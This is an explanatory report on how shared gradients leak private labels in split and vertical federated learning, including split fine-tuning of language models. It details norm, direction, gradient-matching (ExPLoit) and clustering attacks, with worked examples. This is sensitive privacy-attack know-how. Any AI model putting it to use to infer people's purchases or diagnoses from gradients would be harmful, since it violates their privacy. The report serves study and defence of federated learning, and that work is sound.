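# Why shared gradients leak labels in split and vertical federated learning, and why encryption does not prevent it

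## What do the parties exchange, and what is meant to stay private?

Federated learning lets several organisations or devices train one machine-learning model while each keeps its own data. Google proposed it in 2016 for mobile phones. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its user's data, and a central server combines the updates. The phones hold the same kinds of facts about different people, an arrangement that the survey *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) calls horizontal. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different facts about the same people. If all the data were in one table with a row for each person, each party would hold some of the rows in horizontal learning and some of the columns in vertical learning. One column contains the label, which is the outcome the model should predict, and normally only one party holds that column.

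This report uses an example from *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) throughout. An online media platform shows an advertiser's ads to its users and charges the advertiser for each conversion, for instance when a user clicks on an ad and then buys the product. The platform has the users' viewing records. The advertiser knows who bought, because the purchases happen on its own website or app. Both want a model that predicts purchases, but neither wants to hand over its data. The example is realistic, since Wei, Tang and colleagues (2023) released a benchmark for this task in *FedAds*, with data from Alibaba's advertising platform.

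Here the platform is the *feature party*, which holds features but no labels, and the advertiser is the *label party*, which holds the labels and computes the model's error. Many papers call them the "passive party" and the "active party", respectively. The advertiser keeps its purchase list on its own machines but sends the platform a gradient computed from that list, and the platform can often use the gradient to work out who bought.

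Parties to horizontal federated learning exchange model parameters, and each ends up with a complete model that it can use alone. In vertical federated learning, they exchange intermediate values and each keeps only its own piece of the model, so they have to cooperate again for every prediction. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) counts these differences among the reasons why vertical learning is more exposed. A vertical message concerns one record that the recipient can identify, whereas a horizontal update blends many records. The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) warns in general terms against assuming that the data exchanged in federated learning are anonymous.

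### Matching the records

Before training, the platform and the advertiser must find the users they have in common and put them in the same order. The usual tool is private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that shows both sides the identifiers that appear on both lists and hides the rest. As Liu and colleagues point out, the protocol reveals the overlap, so each party learns which of its own users the other also has.

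In some settings, even learning which people the parties share reveals too much. Hardy, Henecka and colleagues (2017), in *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data*, observe that a match with a medical database could reveal that a person has a particular condition. Their protocol also doesn't require a shared identifier. Each party hashes fragments of names, birth dates and similar details into a string of bits, and a third party compares the strings and pairs the most similar ones. The third party then tells each data holder how to reorder its rows and sends an encrypted mask that marks the true matches, so neither holder learns which people they share.

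It is uncertain how often exact matching works in practice. *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of related databases from a large corpus extracted from Wikidata. Only 0.2% of the pairs matched in full, 3.5% matched in part, and 70.9% shared some columns but no exact record. The remaining 25.4% had no column in common. However, these are reference tables with 118 rows on average, so they poorly represent two firms that work together because they serve the same customers. Some applications match people by phone number. Wu and colleagues also report that very few systems have reached real-world use, which is compatible with the strong growth in commercial projects that Liu and colleagues describe if that growth began from almost nothing.

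### One training step

The two parties split a network, which is a chain of layers, at one layer called the *cut layer*. The platform owns the layers before it, called the *bottom model* $f$, and the advertiser owns the layers after it, called the *top model* $h$. The parties train the network on small batches of matched users.

For one user in the batch, the platform feeds the viewing record $x$ through the bottom model and obtains a list of $d$ numbers, the *embedding* $z = f(x)$, which it sends to the advertiser. The advertiser feeds $z$ through the top model, adding features of its own if it has any, and gets a single number $\ell = h(z)$, the logit. A logit can take any value, so the advertiser converts it into a probability of purchase with the sigmoid function:

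$$p = \sigma(\ell) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}}$$

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of −2 gives about 0.12. The advertiser then compares $p$ with the label $y$, which is 1 for a buyer and 0 for anyone else, by means of the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

One of the two terms in the loss is always zero. With $p = 0.12$, the loss is about 2.1 if the user bought and about 0.13 if not. The embedding and the prediction are the same in both cases, so the difference in loss comes only from the label.

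The advertiser then works backwards from the loss, using the chain rule to compute the gradient. A gradient is a list of derivatives, each giving the rate at which the loss changes with one input. The chain rule says that if $L$ depends on $\ell$ and $\ell$ depends on $z$, the rate at which $L$ changes with $z$ is the rate at which $L$ changes with $\ell$ times the rate at which $\ell$ changes with $z$.

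$$g = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell}\cdot\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = (p-y)\,\nabla h(z)$$

This $g$ is the *cut-layer gradient*, a list of $d$ numbers, the same length as the embedding. Its first factor, the predicted probability minus the true label, is the *residual*. The second factor depends on the top model and the embedding but not on this user's label, so the label affects $g$ only through the residual.

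The advertiser updates its top model and sends $g$ back. The platform applies the chain rule once more, to get from the embedding to the weights $\theta$ of its bottom model, and averages over the $B$ users in the batch:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \theta}$$

It subtracts a small multiple of this *batch-averaged gradient* from its weights, and the next step begins.

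The platform has sent the advertiser a table of embeddings, and the advertiser has returned a table of gradients, each with $B$ rows and $d$ columns. The platform knows which user each row belongs to because the records were matched. In the set-up of Li and colleagues, it also picks the users for each batch. The advertiser cannot shuffle or average the gradient rows before sending them, because the platform has to multiply each $g_i$ by the derivative of that same user's embedding. Both tables are sent unencrypted in the basic protocol and encrypted in stronger ones.

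Where there are more than two possible outcomes, say $K$ different diagnoses, the top model produces $K$ logits and the softmax function takes the place of the sigmoid:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\ell_j}}$$

The $K$ probabilities add up to 1, and the loss is $-\log p_c$, where $c$ is the true class. The label can be written as a list $y$ with a 1 in position $c$ and 0 elsewhere. The residual then still has the same form, with one entry $p_k - y_k$ for each class.

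### Where the network divides

Vertical federated learning covers any model trained on columns that different parties own, including logistic regression and decision trees. Split learning is a way of dividing a neural network, whoever owns the data. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma et al., 2018) describes several versions for hospitals. In the simplest, a clinic runs the layers up to the cut and a server runs the rest, so the clinic must give the server its labels. In another, a radiology centre and a pathology centre each compute an embedding for the same patients, and a server joins the two embeddings and completes the prediction. This second version is both split learning and vertical federated learning, and the platform and the advertiser train in the same way.

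Some vertical systems have no trainable top model. Each party's bottom model produces its own share of the logit, and the label party adds up the shares and applies the sigmoid or softmax. Liu and colleagues call this aggVFL and the version with a trainable top model splitVFL. The difference matters a lot to an attacker because, without a top model, the factor $\nabla h(z)$ drops out and the gradient that comes back is just the residual.

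Vepakomma and colleagues also proposed a three-part arrangement for data owners who do not want to share their labels. They called it U-shaped because the data pass from the client to the server and back. The client keeps the first and last layers, and the server has only the middle ones. This is now one way to fine-tune large language models on rented hardware, and *Gradient Mirage* (Miao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) explains why the labels need shielding there. A language model trains by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), so the labels are the client's own text shifted by one position, and a server that had them would have the text.

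Each step of the three-part version takes four messages. The client sends the output of its bottom layers, and the server returns the output of the middle layers. The client then finishes the prediction, computes the loss (a softmax cross-entropy at every token position, averaged over the valid positions) and sends the server the gradient with respect to the middle layers' output, which the server needs to train those layers. The server sends back the gradient the client needs to train its bottom layers. Here the client owns both the features and the labels, so there are no records to match, and the server is the party that could infer labels. The gradient it receives has a separate row for every token of every example. *Receiving party* means whoever is sent such a gradient, whether a platform with viewing records or a server that rents out computation.

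### What the labels are worth, and to whom

A list of purchases is commercially valuable and often personal. In other applications the label is a diagnosis or a loan default, and Jiang, Fu and colleagues say in *LEA* (2026) that only authorised bodies should be able to see such records. Fu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (2022), add that a participant could sell stolen labels or use them to build a competing service. They also describe the usual arrangement, in which the feature party contributes columns for a fee but does not receive the labels, and the label party keeps the finished model.

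A *label inference attack* is any method that a party without labels uses to work out the labels of training examples. Most of the research assumes an *honest-but-curious* attacker. Hardy and colleagues use a strict definition of the term, in which the participants follow the protocol and do not collude, but infer as much as they can from the messages they receive. They think the assumption is reasonable because both data holders want an accurate model. The attacker also needs to do very little. For example, a platform can use its own computers to sort a table of gradients it has already received, and the advertiser could not detect this.

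An active, or malicious, attacker departs from the protocol. According to Yu and colleagues, it may falsify its inputs or embeddings, change its own training algorithm, or alter the gradients it passes on, but it must keep the joint model working well enough to avoid suspicion. Fu and colleagues tested an attacker that enlarges the updates to its own bottom model so that the joint model relies more heavily on that bottom model. Some papers, including *LADSG* (2025), list "direct" attacks, which read labels from the returned gradients, as a further type. "Direct" describes the source of the information rather than the attacker's behavior, so an honest-but-curious attacker can also carry out a direct attack.

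Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows beforehand. Li and colleagues assume that the platform knows general facts about the two groups, such as that buyers are the minority (they note that conversion rates rarely exceed 30%), but has no inside knowledge about individual users. Other attacks need a few dozen labelled examples. Miao and colleagues, who attack a language model split into three parts, assume that the server knows the pretrained weights that the client's top layers started from, but not the current weights.

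### Measuring a leak

Li and colleagues introduced the *leak AUC* to compare attacks on two-class labels. The attacker computes a score $r(g)$ from each cut-layer gradient, such as its length, and guesses "bought" whenever the score exceeds a threshold $t$. Each threshold gives a true positive rate, the share of buyers the attacker flags, and a false positive rate, the share of non-buyers it flags. The leak AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen buyer scores higher than a randomly chosen non-buyer, with ties counted as half.

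Suppose two buyers score 0.9 and 0.4 and three non-buyers score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The buyer scores higher in five of the six pairs of a buyer and a non-buyer, so the leak AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 means the score is no better than chance, and 1 means some threshold separates the groups completely. Values near 0 are as bad for the advertiser as values near 1, because the attacker can reverse the ranking. The advertiser can compute the leak AUC for every batch during training because it has both the gradients and the labels.

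Leak AUC is calculated for one scoring rule at a time, so a low value shows only that an attacker using that rule would learn little about the labels. It also doesn't account for how rare buyers are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users bought, and a threshold catches 80% of the buyers and 10% of everyone else, which is typical of a leak AUC around 0.9. The attacker then flags 80 buyers and 990 non-buyers.

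## How do the sign and size of one example's gradient reveal its label?

The advertiser returns the gradient $g = (p-y)\,\nabla h(z)$ for one user, and the label $y$ affects it only through the residual $p-y$. The predicted probability $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the residual is negative for every buyer and positive for every non-buyer. A platform that could see the residual would therefore know the label. It usually sees the residual multiplied by a vector it doesn't know, but the length and direction of the product are often enough to infer the label.

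### The residual with two classes

The residual comes from differentiating the loss with respect to the logit $\ell$. For a buyer, the loss is $-\log p$, which equals $\log(1+e^{-\ell})$. For a non-buyer, it is $-\log(1-p)$, which equals $\log(1+e^{\ell})$. The derivatives are

$$\frac{d}{d\ell}\log(1+e^{-\ell}) = \frac{-e^{-\ell}}{1+e^{-\ell}} = p-1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d}{d\ell}\log(1+e^{\ell}) = \frac{e^{\ell}}{1+e^{\ell}} = p$$

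In both cases the residual is $p-y$. For a user with a 10% predicted chance of buying, it is −0.9 if the user bought and 0.1 if not.

The sign must differ between buyers and non-buyers for the model to learn. Gradient descent moves each logit opposite to its derivative, so a negative residual raises the prediction for a buyer and a positive one lowers it for a non-buyer. Using a different loss would not help the advertiser hide the labels much. For example, the derivative of the squared error $\tfrac12(p-y)^2$ with respect to the logit is $(p-y)\,p(1-p)$, which has the same sign as the residual $p-y$.

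In systems without a trainable top model, every feature party receives the bare residual and can learn the label by checking whether that number is negative. A party whose data contribute almost nothing to the prediction receives the same residual as the party with the best data, so it learns the labels just as well.

### More than two classes

With $K$ classes and true class $c$, writing out the softmax in the loss $-\log p_c$ gives

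$$L = -\ell_c + \log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\ell_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_k} = \begin{cases} p_k & k \neq c\\ p_k - 1 & k = c\end{cases}$$

Every entry of the gradient with respect to the logits is positive except the one for the true class. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) states as a lemma that whoever learns this gradient learns the label. Suppose a model for three diagnoses predicts $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and the patient has diagnosis 2. The gradient is $(0.7, -0.8, 0.1)$. The model gave diagnosis 1 the highest probability, but the negative entry is in position 2. The entries add up to zero, so the negative entry always equals the sum of the others in magnitude. If the model later becomes almost certain of the right answer, with $p = (0.01, 0.98, 0.01)$, the gradient shrinks to $(0.01,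 -0.02, 0.01)$, but the second entry is still the negative one.

Researchers knew the rule from horizontal federated learning. *User-Level Label Leakage from Gradients in Federated Learning* (Wainakh, Ventola and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work that identified a single example's label from negative gradients in the last layer's weights.

### A worked example with a top model

With a trainable top model, the platform receives the residual multiplied by $\nabla h(z)$ rather than the residual alone. The simplest such model is linear. Suppose the embedding has two numbers and the advertiser computes the logit as $2z_1 + z_2$, possibly plus a constant. Then $\nabla h(z)$ is the weight vector $w = (2, 1)$ for every user, and the platform receives $w$ multiplied by the residual.

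| User | Predicted probability | Bought? | Residual | Gradient sent to the platform | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | yes | −0.9 | (−1.8, −0.9) | 2.01 |
| B | 0.1 | no | 0.1 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.22 |
| C | 0.8 | yes | −0.2 | (−0.4, −0.2) | 0.45 |
| D | 0.8 | no | 0.8 | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.79 |

The platform knows neither $w$ nor the predictions, but it can see that A's gradient is nine times as long as B's and points the opposite way. Either fact separates the buyer from the non-buyer. Between C and D, however, the longer gradient belongs to the non-buyer, because the model predicted that both would buy and so made the larger error on the one who didn't. Direction still separates buyers from non-buyers, since the gradients of A and C point one way and those of B and D point the other.

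### Reading labels from lengths

The first attack that Li and colleagues propose ranks users by the length, or norm, of their gradients, and guesses that the longest belong to buyers. The length is the product of two factors:

$$\lVert g\rVert = |p-y|\cdot\lVert \nabla h(z)\rVert$$

The attack works if the model makes larger errors on buyers than on non-buyers, and if the second factor has about the same size in both groups. Li and colleagues observed both. They attribute the larger errors to how people shop. Someone with no interest in a product will never buy it, and a model can learn to predict this with near certainty. An interested person buys only some of the time, depending on money and time, so the model cannot be as sure about any buyer.

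They say the second factor is naturally similar across the two groups because $\nabla h(z)$ is not a function of the label. This is only partly convincing, because $\nabla h(z)$ does depend on the embedding, and training makes the embeddings of buyers and non-buyers different. With a linear top model the factor is the same for every example, but with any other top model its similarity across the groups has to be measured.

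Li and colleagues measured this leak in 2021 on a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo. Their network added the output of a deep part to that of a simple linear part. The platform had the first three layers of the deep part, with 128 units each, and the advertiser had the other three layers and the linear part, so the top model was much more complicated than the one in the table. They trained on batches of 1,024 examples and examined the gradients after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 steps. The leak AUC of the gradient's length was above 0.9 each time. A full run takes about 20,000 steps, so these measurements cover only about the first 2.5% of training.

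#### Balanced classes

A little algebra shows when lengths mislead. Take a buyer with predicted probability $p_a$ and a non-buyer with $p_b$, and suppose that $\nabla h$ has the same length for both. The buyer's gradient is longer when $1-p_a > p_b$, that is, when

$$p_a + p_b < 1$$

If purchases are rare, the model gives almost everyone a low probability, so the two probabilities in almost every pair sum to less than 1. If half the users buy and the model is equally unsure about both groups, the sum is above 1 as often as below it, and the leak AUC is 0.5. Gradient lengths also reveal little at the start of training, even when buyers are rare, because an untrained network typically gives everyone a probability near 0.5.

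*ExPLoit* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2021) concludes that the attack works only when one class is much rarer than the other. Li and colleagues give a counterexample with equally large classes. Each user has one feature, a number between 0 and 2. All buyers and 10% of non-buyers lie between 0 and 1, and the other 90% of non-buyers lie between 1 and 2. The best possible model gives everyone below 1 a 10/11 probability of being a buyer and everyone above 1 a probability of 0. The error is then 1/11 for every buyer, 10/11 for the non-buyers below 1, and 0 for the other non-buyers. If the second factor is constant, a buyer has a longer gradient than a randomly chosen non-buyer 90% of the time, which is a leak AUC of 0.9. However, the non-buyers below 1 have the longest gradients, so an attacker who flagged only the longest gradients as buyers would pick non-buyers.

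The counterexample therefore shows that lengths can leak labels in balanced data when one class is harder to predict than the other, but not how common this is. *A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) measures leakage without any protection on three balanced and three imbalanced datasets, all with two classes. The table converts the paper's results from points above chance to leak AUC. Where it gives two values, they come from two neural network designs.

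| Dataset | Classes | Leak AUC from length | Leak AUC from direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | imbalanced | 0.999 and 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Credit | imbalanced | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| NUSWIDE, imbalanced version | imbalanced | 0.869 and 0.898 | 1.000 |
| BHI | balanced | 0.833 and 0.862 | 1.000 |
| NUSWIDE, balanced version | balanced | 0.677 and 0.705 | 1.000 |
| Vehicle | balanced | 0.556 | 1.000 |

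Balancing the classes clearly weakens the attack that uses gradient lengths. The two versions of NUSWIDE come closest to a controlled comparison, and the leak AUC is about 0.19 lower on the balanced one. On Vehicle, the attack does little better than guessing. But it still works quite well on BHI, a balanced image dataset, so Kariyappa and Qureshi's conclusion is too strong.

The Criteo row also shows that a label can leak even when it is hard to predict. The joint models scored about 70 out of 100 at predicting the label, yet the lengths of the gradients separated the two classes almost perfectly. The advertiser computes each gradient from the actual label, so the platform can learn facts about a user that no model could have predicted from the features. Poor predictions help this attack when positives are rare. If a model had learned only that 10% of users buy, it would assign everyone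 a probability of 0.1, and every buyer's error would be nine times as large as every non-buyer's.

#### Late in training

As a model fits its training data better, $p_a$ moves towards 1 and $p_b$ towards 0, so their sum approaches 1. Which gradient is longer then depends on which class the model fits more closely. This is hard to predict in theory, but the leak persisted in the experiments.

Kariyappa and Qureshi repeated the attack on a different Criteo dataset, a log of ad clicks, 90% of which led to no purchase. They trained for five epochs, or passes through the data, and the attack became more accurate in later epochs because the gap between the two labels' gradient lengths grew. They chose the threshold using the true labels, which a real attacker could not do, so their accuracy is the best the attack could achieve. A real attacker who knew roughly what share of clicks lead to a purchase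 could flag that share as purchases, starting from the longest gradient.

Li and colleagues trained for much longer on ISIC, a set of skin images labeled by whether the patient has melanoma. Fewer than 2% of the original images were positive. They kept all 584 positives and nine times as many negatives, so most batches would contain positives. Without protection, the leak AUC stayed close to 1 for both the gradient's length and its direction throughout the 1,000 epochs (about 35,000 steps).

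A gradient reveals the label unless it is exactly zero. Rounding can make it zero. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, $p$ rounds to 1 once the logit exceeds about 17, and the residual for a buyer is then 0. By then, the platform has received gradients for the same user in many epochs. The label doesn't change, so the platform needs to read it correctly only once.

### Reading labels from directions

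The second attack by Li and colleagues ignores length. It uses the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For two users $a$ and $b$,

$$\cos(g_a, g_b) = \operatorname{sgn}(p_a-y_a)\cdot\operatorname{sgn}(p_b-y_b)\cdot\cos\big(\nabla h(z_a), \nabla h(z_b)\big)$$

where sgn is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The sizes of the residuals have cancelled out, so it no longer matters how confident the model was about either user. The product of the two signs is 1 if the users have the same label and −1 if they have different labels. This part is exact. The attack also needs the last factor to be positive, which means that the top model's gradients for any two users form an acute angle. If they do, two gradients with the same label always have a positive cosine,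 and two with different labels always have a negative one.

In the Criteo experiment, the angles were acute at all five steps. Li and colleagues measured the leak by giving the attacker the gradient of one randomly chosen positive example from each batch and scoring every example by its cosine with that gradient. The leak AUC was 1 each time. The same score gave an AUC of 1.000 on all six datasets in the table above, including Vehicle, where length was almost useless. A defence that only made all the gradients equally long would therefore still leak the labels. Their own defence, Marvell, is designed to add noise that hides differences in both length and direction.

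The platform also backpropagates the gradient it receives through its own layers, which gives it a gradient for each user at every layer that it can use to infer labels. On ISIC, Li and colleagues applied both scores at the platform's first layer, and the labels still leaked consistently.

#### Why the angles are usually acute

Li and colleagues attribute the acute angles to the activation functions that a network applies between its layers. The common ones never slope downwards. ReLU, for instance, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero, so its slope is either 1 or 0. The researchers argue that the gradients of these functions therefore have no negative coordinates, so any two of them form an angle of at most 90 degrees.

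This isn't sufficient. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of the activation functions by the weights of the layers, and weights can be negative. Suppose that the embedding is a single number $z$ and the top model is

$$h(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) - 4.2 = |z| - 4.2$$

One user has $z = 2$ and another has $z = -2$, and both have a logit of −2.2 and a predicted probability of 0.1. But $h$ slopes upwards at the first point and downwards at the second, so if neither user buys, the platform receives a gradient of 0.1 for the first user and −0.1 for the second. The attack would put the two non-buyers in different groups.

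The acute angles are therefore an empirical pattern that no theorem guarantees. A likely reason is that the gradient of a small ReLU network depends on $z$ only through which units are active, meaning their output is nonzero. Two users who activate mostly the same units get similar gradients from the top model. The six datasets in the table support the pattern only for shallow top models. Four of the tests used two layers, and the other two used logistic regression with no top model.

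#### Directions with many classes

Jiang and colleagues list both attacks as limited to two classes. Part of the direction attack carries over to more. With a linear top model, each class $k$ has its own weight vector $w_k$, and the gradient is

$$g = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - y_k)\,w_k$$

*HASSLE* (He and Chang, 2025) uses this formula to explain why, with two classes, all the gradients at one training step lie on a single line. The two residuals are equal and opposite, so $g = (p_1-y_1)(w_1-w_2)$. With more classes, the gradients no longer share a line, but the true class still has the only negative coefficient. Early in training, when the model gives each class a probability of about $1/K$, that coefficient is also by far the largest in magnitude. With ten classes, it is about −0.9, and the others are about 0.1. If the weight vectors point in unrelated directions, as they usually do at the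 start, the gradient points roughly away from the true class's vector. An attacker who knows one example of a class can then look for other gradients that point in the same direction.

*Similarity-based Label Inference Attack against Training and Inference of Split Learning* (2022) uses a related idea to cluster examples. It treats the cosine between two gradients just before the final layer as the cosine between their residual vectors, which is exact if that layer's weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long. With ten classes and equal predictions, the cosine is 1 for examples of the same class and −1/9 for examples of different classes, so the groups are still easy to tell apart even though they no longer point in opposite directions.

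The separation gets worse when the top model has several layers. He and Chang report that earlier attacks based on gradient direction are accurate with two classes but become much less accurate when the data have more classes and the top model has more than one layer. An attacker then needs other methods, such as training an imitation of the top model.

### Working out which group bought

The platform can sort the users into two groups by gradient direction alone, but it can't tell from direction which group bought. It has to work that out only once for the whole dataset, and it can often do so from general knowledge.

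Li and colleagues suggest that the platform count, for each user, how many of the other gradients in the batch have a positive cosine with that user's gradient. If more than half do, the user belongs to the larger group. The platform knows that most people who see an ad don't buy, so it can label the larger group as non-buyers without knowing the exact purchase rate.

Counting can go wrong in small batches. If 30% of users buy, buyers are the majority in about 5% of random batches of ten, but practically never in batches of 1,024. With small batches, the platform could pool the gradients from neighbouring steps, because the top model's weights change little from one step to the next.

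When the classes are about equally common, the platform needs another clue, and one user whose label it knows is enough. He and Chang suggest that an attacker could get one by phishing, by using a stolen password, or by paying a customer the two parties share. The platform might also have an employee who bought the product. If the classes are somewhat unequal but the attacker doesn't know which is rarer, public statistics may help. Kariyappa and Qureshi point out that average conversion rates for online ads are publicly available and that the prevalence of a disease is often known.

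The same problem arises when a company rents out a language model. Zmushko, Mansurov and colleagues (2024), in *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training*, fine-tuned a large model, DeBERTa-v2-XXL, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The server ran the model, and the client kept the labels and a small final layer. Although the training changed less than 0.1% of the model's parameters, plots of the gradients that the client sent back showed clusters by label at each stage of training, and a standard clustering algorithm would have separated them. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) still lists attacks on this kind of training that score gradients by their length and similarity.

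Positive and negative sentences are about equally common in that dataset, so counting would not reliably show which cluster is positive. Zmushko and colleagues describe this as the one bit of information missing from the gradients. In their set-up, however, the client sends the server the sentences, so the server could find the missing bit by reading a few of them.

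## Can labels be recovered when the label party's layers are deep and private?

When there are two classes and the top model is shallow, the platform can sort users by the direction of their gradients. With many classes or many layers, it can no longer read the label from a sign. For $K$ classes, the gradient that the label party sends back is

$$g = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-y_k)\,\nabla \ell_k(z)$$

where $\nabla \ell_k(z)$ gives the rate at which the logit of class $k$ changes with each number in the embedding. The true class still has the only negative coefficient, but the receiving party sees only the total. If the top model has several layers, the vectors $\nabla \ell_k(z)$ also vary from one example to the next, so the gradients of two patients with the same diagnosis may point in quite different directions.

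Some structure survives. Similar embeddings usually have similar vectors $\nabla \ell_k(z)$, so examples of one class still tend to receive similar gradients. Each example also has only $K$ possible gradients, one for each label it could have. If $c$ is the true class, the formula becomes

$$g = \sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,\nabla \ell_k(z)\;-\;\nabla \ell_c(z)$$

The sum is the same whatever the label is, and only the vector subtracted from it changes. Suppose a model for three diagnoses predicts $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ from an embedding of two numbers, and the three vectors are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. The sum is then $(0.6, 0.1)$, and the possible gradients are:

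| True diagnosis | Gradient |
|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.4, 0.1) |
| 2 | (0.6, −0.9) |
| 3 | (1.6, 1.1) |

An attacker can't tell the diagnosis from the signs of the gradient's entries, and the gradient for diagnosis 3 has no negative entry. But an attacker who has this table and receives $(0.6, -0.9)$ knows that the patient has diagnosis 2.

Anyone who knows the top model can draw up such a table for every example. *Evaluating Privacy Leakage in Split Learning* (Qiu, Leontiadis and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of attack by a server that holds some of the features, while users' devices hold the labels and the remaining features. The server has access to the devices' part of the model but not their features, so it tries every combination of private features and label, computes the gradient each would produce, and keeps the combination whose gradient is closest to the one it received. For census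 records, it tried 840 combinations per person, which took about 17 seconds. The server recovered every label on all three datasets, including a log of ad clicks on which the joint model predicted poorly, with an AUC of 0.66. When seven features were private, the server recovered several of them inaccurately but still got every label right.

If the label party keeps its top model private, the party receiving the gradients cannot calculate the labels directly. It can still try to train an imitation of the top model, or group the gradients by similarity, which requires no model. If the parties are fine-tuning a language model, the imitation can start from published weights.

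### Learning the top model and the labels together

Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed the ExPLoit attack in 2021 for a feature party that knows neither the weights nor the architecture of the top model. The attacker follows the protocol and, for each example, records the embedding $z_i$ it sent and the gradient $g_i$ it received. It then creates a stand-in top model with random weights and a stand-in label $y'_i$ for each example. Each stand-in label is the softmax of $K$ adjustable numbers, so at first it spreads its probability over several classes.

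The attacker now replays the training step on its own computers. It feeds $z_i$ through the stand-in model to get a prediction $p'_i$, computes the loss against $y'_i$, and works backwards to a gradient $g'_i$. If the stand-in model and labels were right, $g'_i$ would equal the recorded $g_i$. The attacker adjusts both by gradient descent to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_i-g'_i\rVert \;+\; \lambda_1\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[H(y'_i,p'_i)]}{H(P)} \;+\; \lambda_2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,P')$$

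where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over examples, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of the last two terms.

The first term measures how far the replayed gradients are from the recorded ones. The second contains the cross-entropy $H(y'_i,p'_i)$ between the stand-in label and the stand-in model's prediction, which falls as each label concentrates on a single class and the model predicts that class. Dividing by $H(P)$, the entropy of the true class shares, keeps the term comparable between datasets with different numbers of classes. The third term compares the known share of each class, $P$, with the shares among the stand-in labels, $P'$, and is zero when they agree. It prevents an attacker from making the second term very small by putting every example in the same class.

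The attacker has no true labels to check its guesses against, so it can't tune the attack for accuracy. Kariyappa and Qureshi instead ran 500 attempts with different learning rates and values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and kept the attempt whose gradients matched best.

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested ExPLoit on the Criteo click log and four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothes), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs). They added Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, in the 2023 conference version. The table gives the percentage of labels recovered from a top model of two fully connected layers, with the whole formula and with parts of it removed.

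| Dataset | Classes | All three terms | Without the class shares | Gradient matching only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99.82 | 68.29 | 17.95 |
| FashionMNIST | 10 | 99.84 | 69.78 | 27.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 99.96 | 99.28 | 99.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 94.38 | 60.78 | 20.38 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 80.61 | 23.58 | 8.88 |
| Criteo | 2 | 99.68 | 99.65 | 97.75 |

The conference version gives 99.53% for CIFAR-10 in its text, although its table still has 99.96%. The difference is too small to matter.

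Knowing the proportion of examples in each class matters most when there are many classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, the attack recovers about 81% of the labels with that knowledge and 24% without it. A real attacker would have to estimate the proportions, but Kariyappa and Qureshi gave their attack the true proportions and did not test it with wrong estimates.

The last column complicates their explanation of why ExPLoit works. They compared it with UnSplit, an attack from the same year that only matches gradients. UnSplit recovered 10.99% of the CIFAR-10 labels, about the same as guessing, and they credit ExPLoit's success to its extra terms. But ExPLoit without those terms still recovered 99.84% on the same dataset. They ran UnSplit with a single learning rate and a slightly different distance measure, so ExPLoit's search over 500 attempts may explain much of the gap. The extra terms clearly help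 on the other image datasets.

#### Where ExPLoit is weaker

On CIFAR-100, ExPLoit recovered 30.65% of the labels from the gradients of the first epoch and 94.4% from those of the tenth. The attacker uses one fixed stand-in for the top model throughout an epoch, while the real top model changes at every step. Those changes get smaller as training goes on, so the stand-in becomes a better approximation.

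The attack also weakens when the label party holds more of the network. An earlier cut gave the top model convolutional layers as well as fully connected ones, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 94.38% to 65.74%. The stand-in had three fully connected layers in both cases. The conference version suggests that an attacker could try several architectures and keep the one with the lowest loss. This seems sensible, but the researchers did not test it.

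ExPLoit sorts examples into groups but does not identify which class each group represents. The percentages above use the most favourable matching of groups to classes. A real attacker would have to work out the matching from the groups' sizes or from one known example per class.

### Grouping gradients by similarity

An attacker can also do without a stand-in model. Liu and Lyu (2022), in *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning*, an early version of the similarity-based attack mentioned above, use only the directions of the recorded gradients. The attacker first scales every gradient to length 1. Between two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1, distance and cosine carry the same information:

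$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos(u,v)$$

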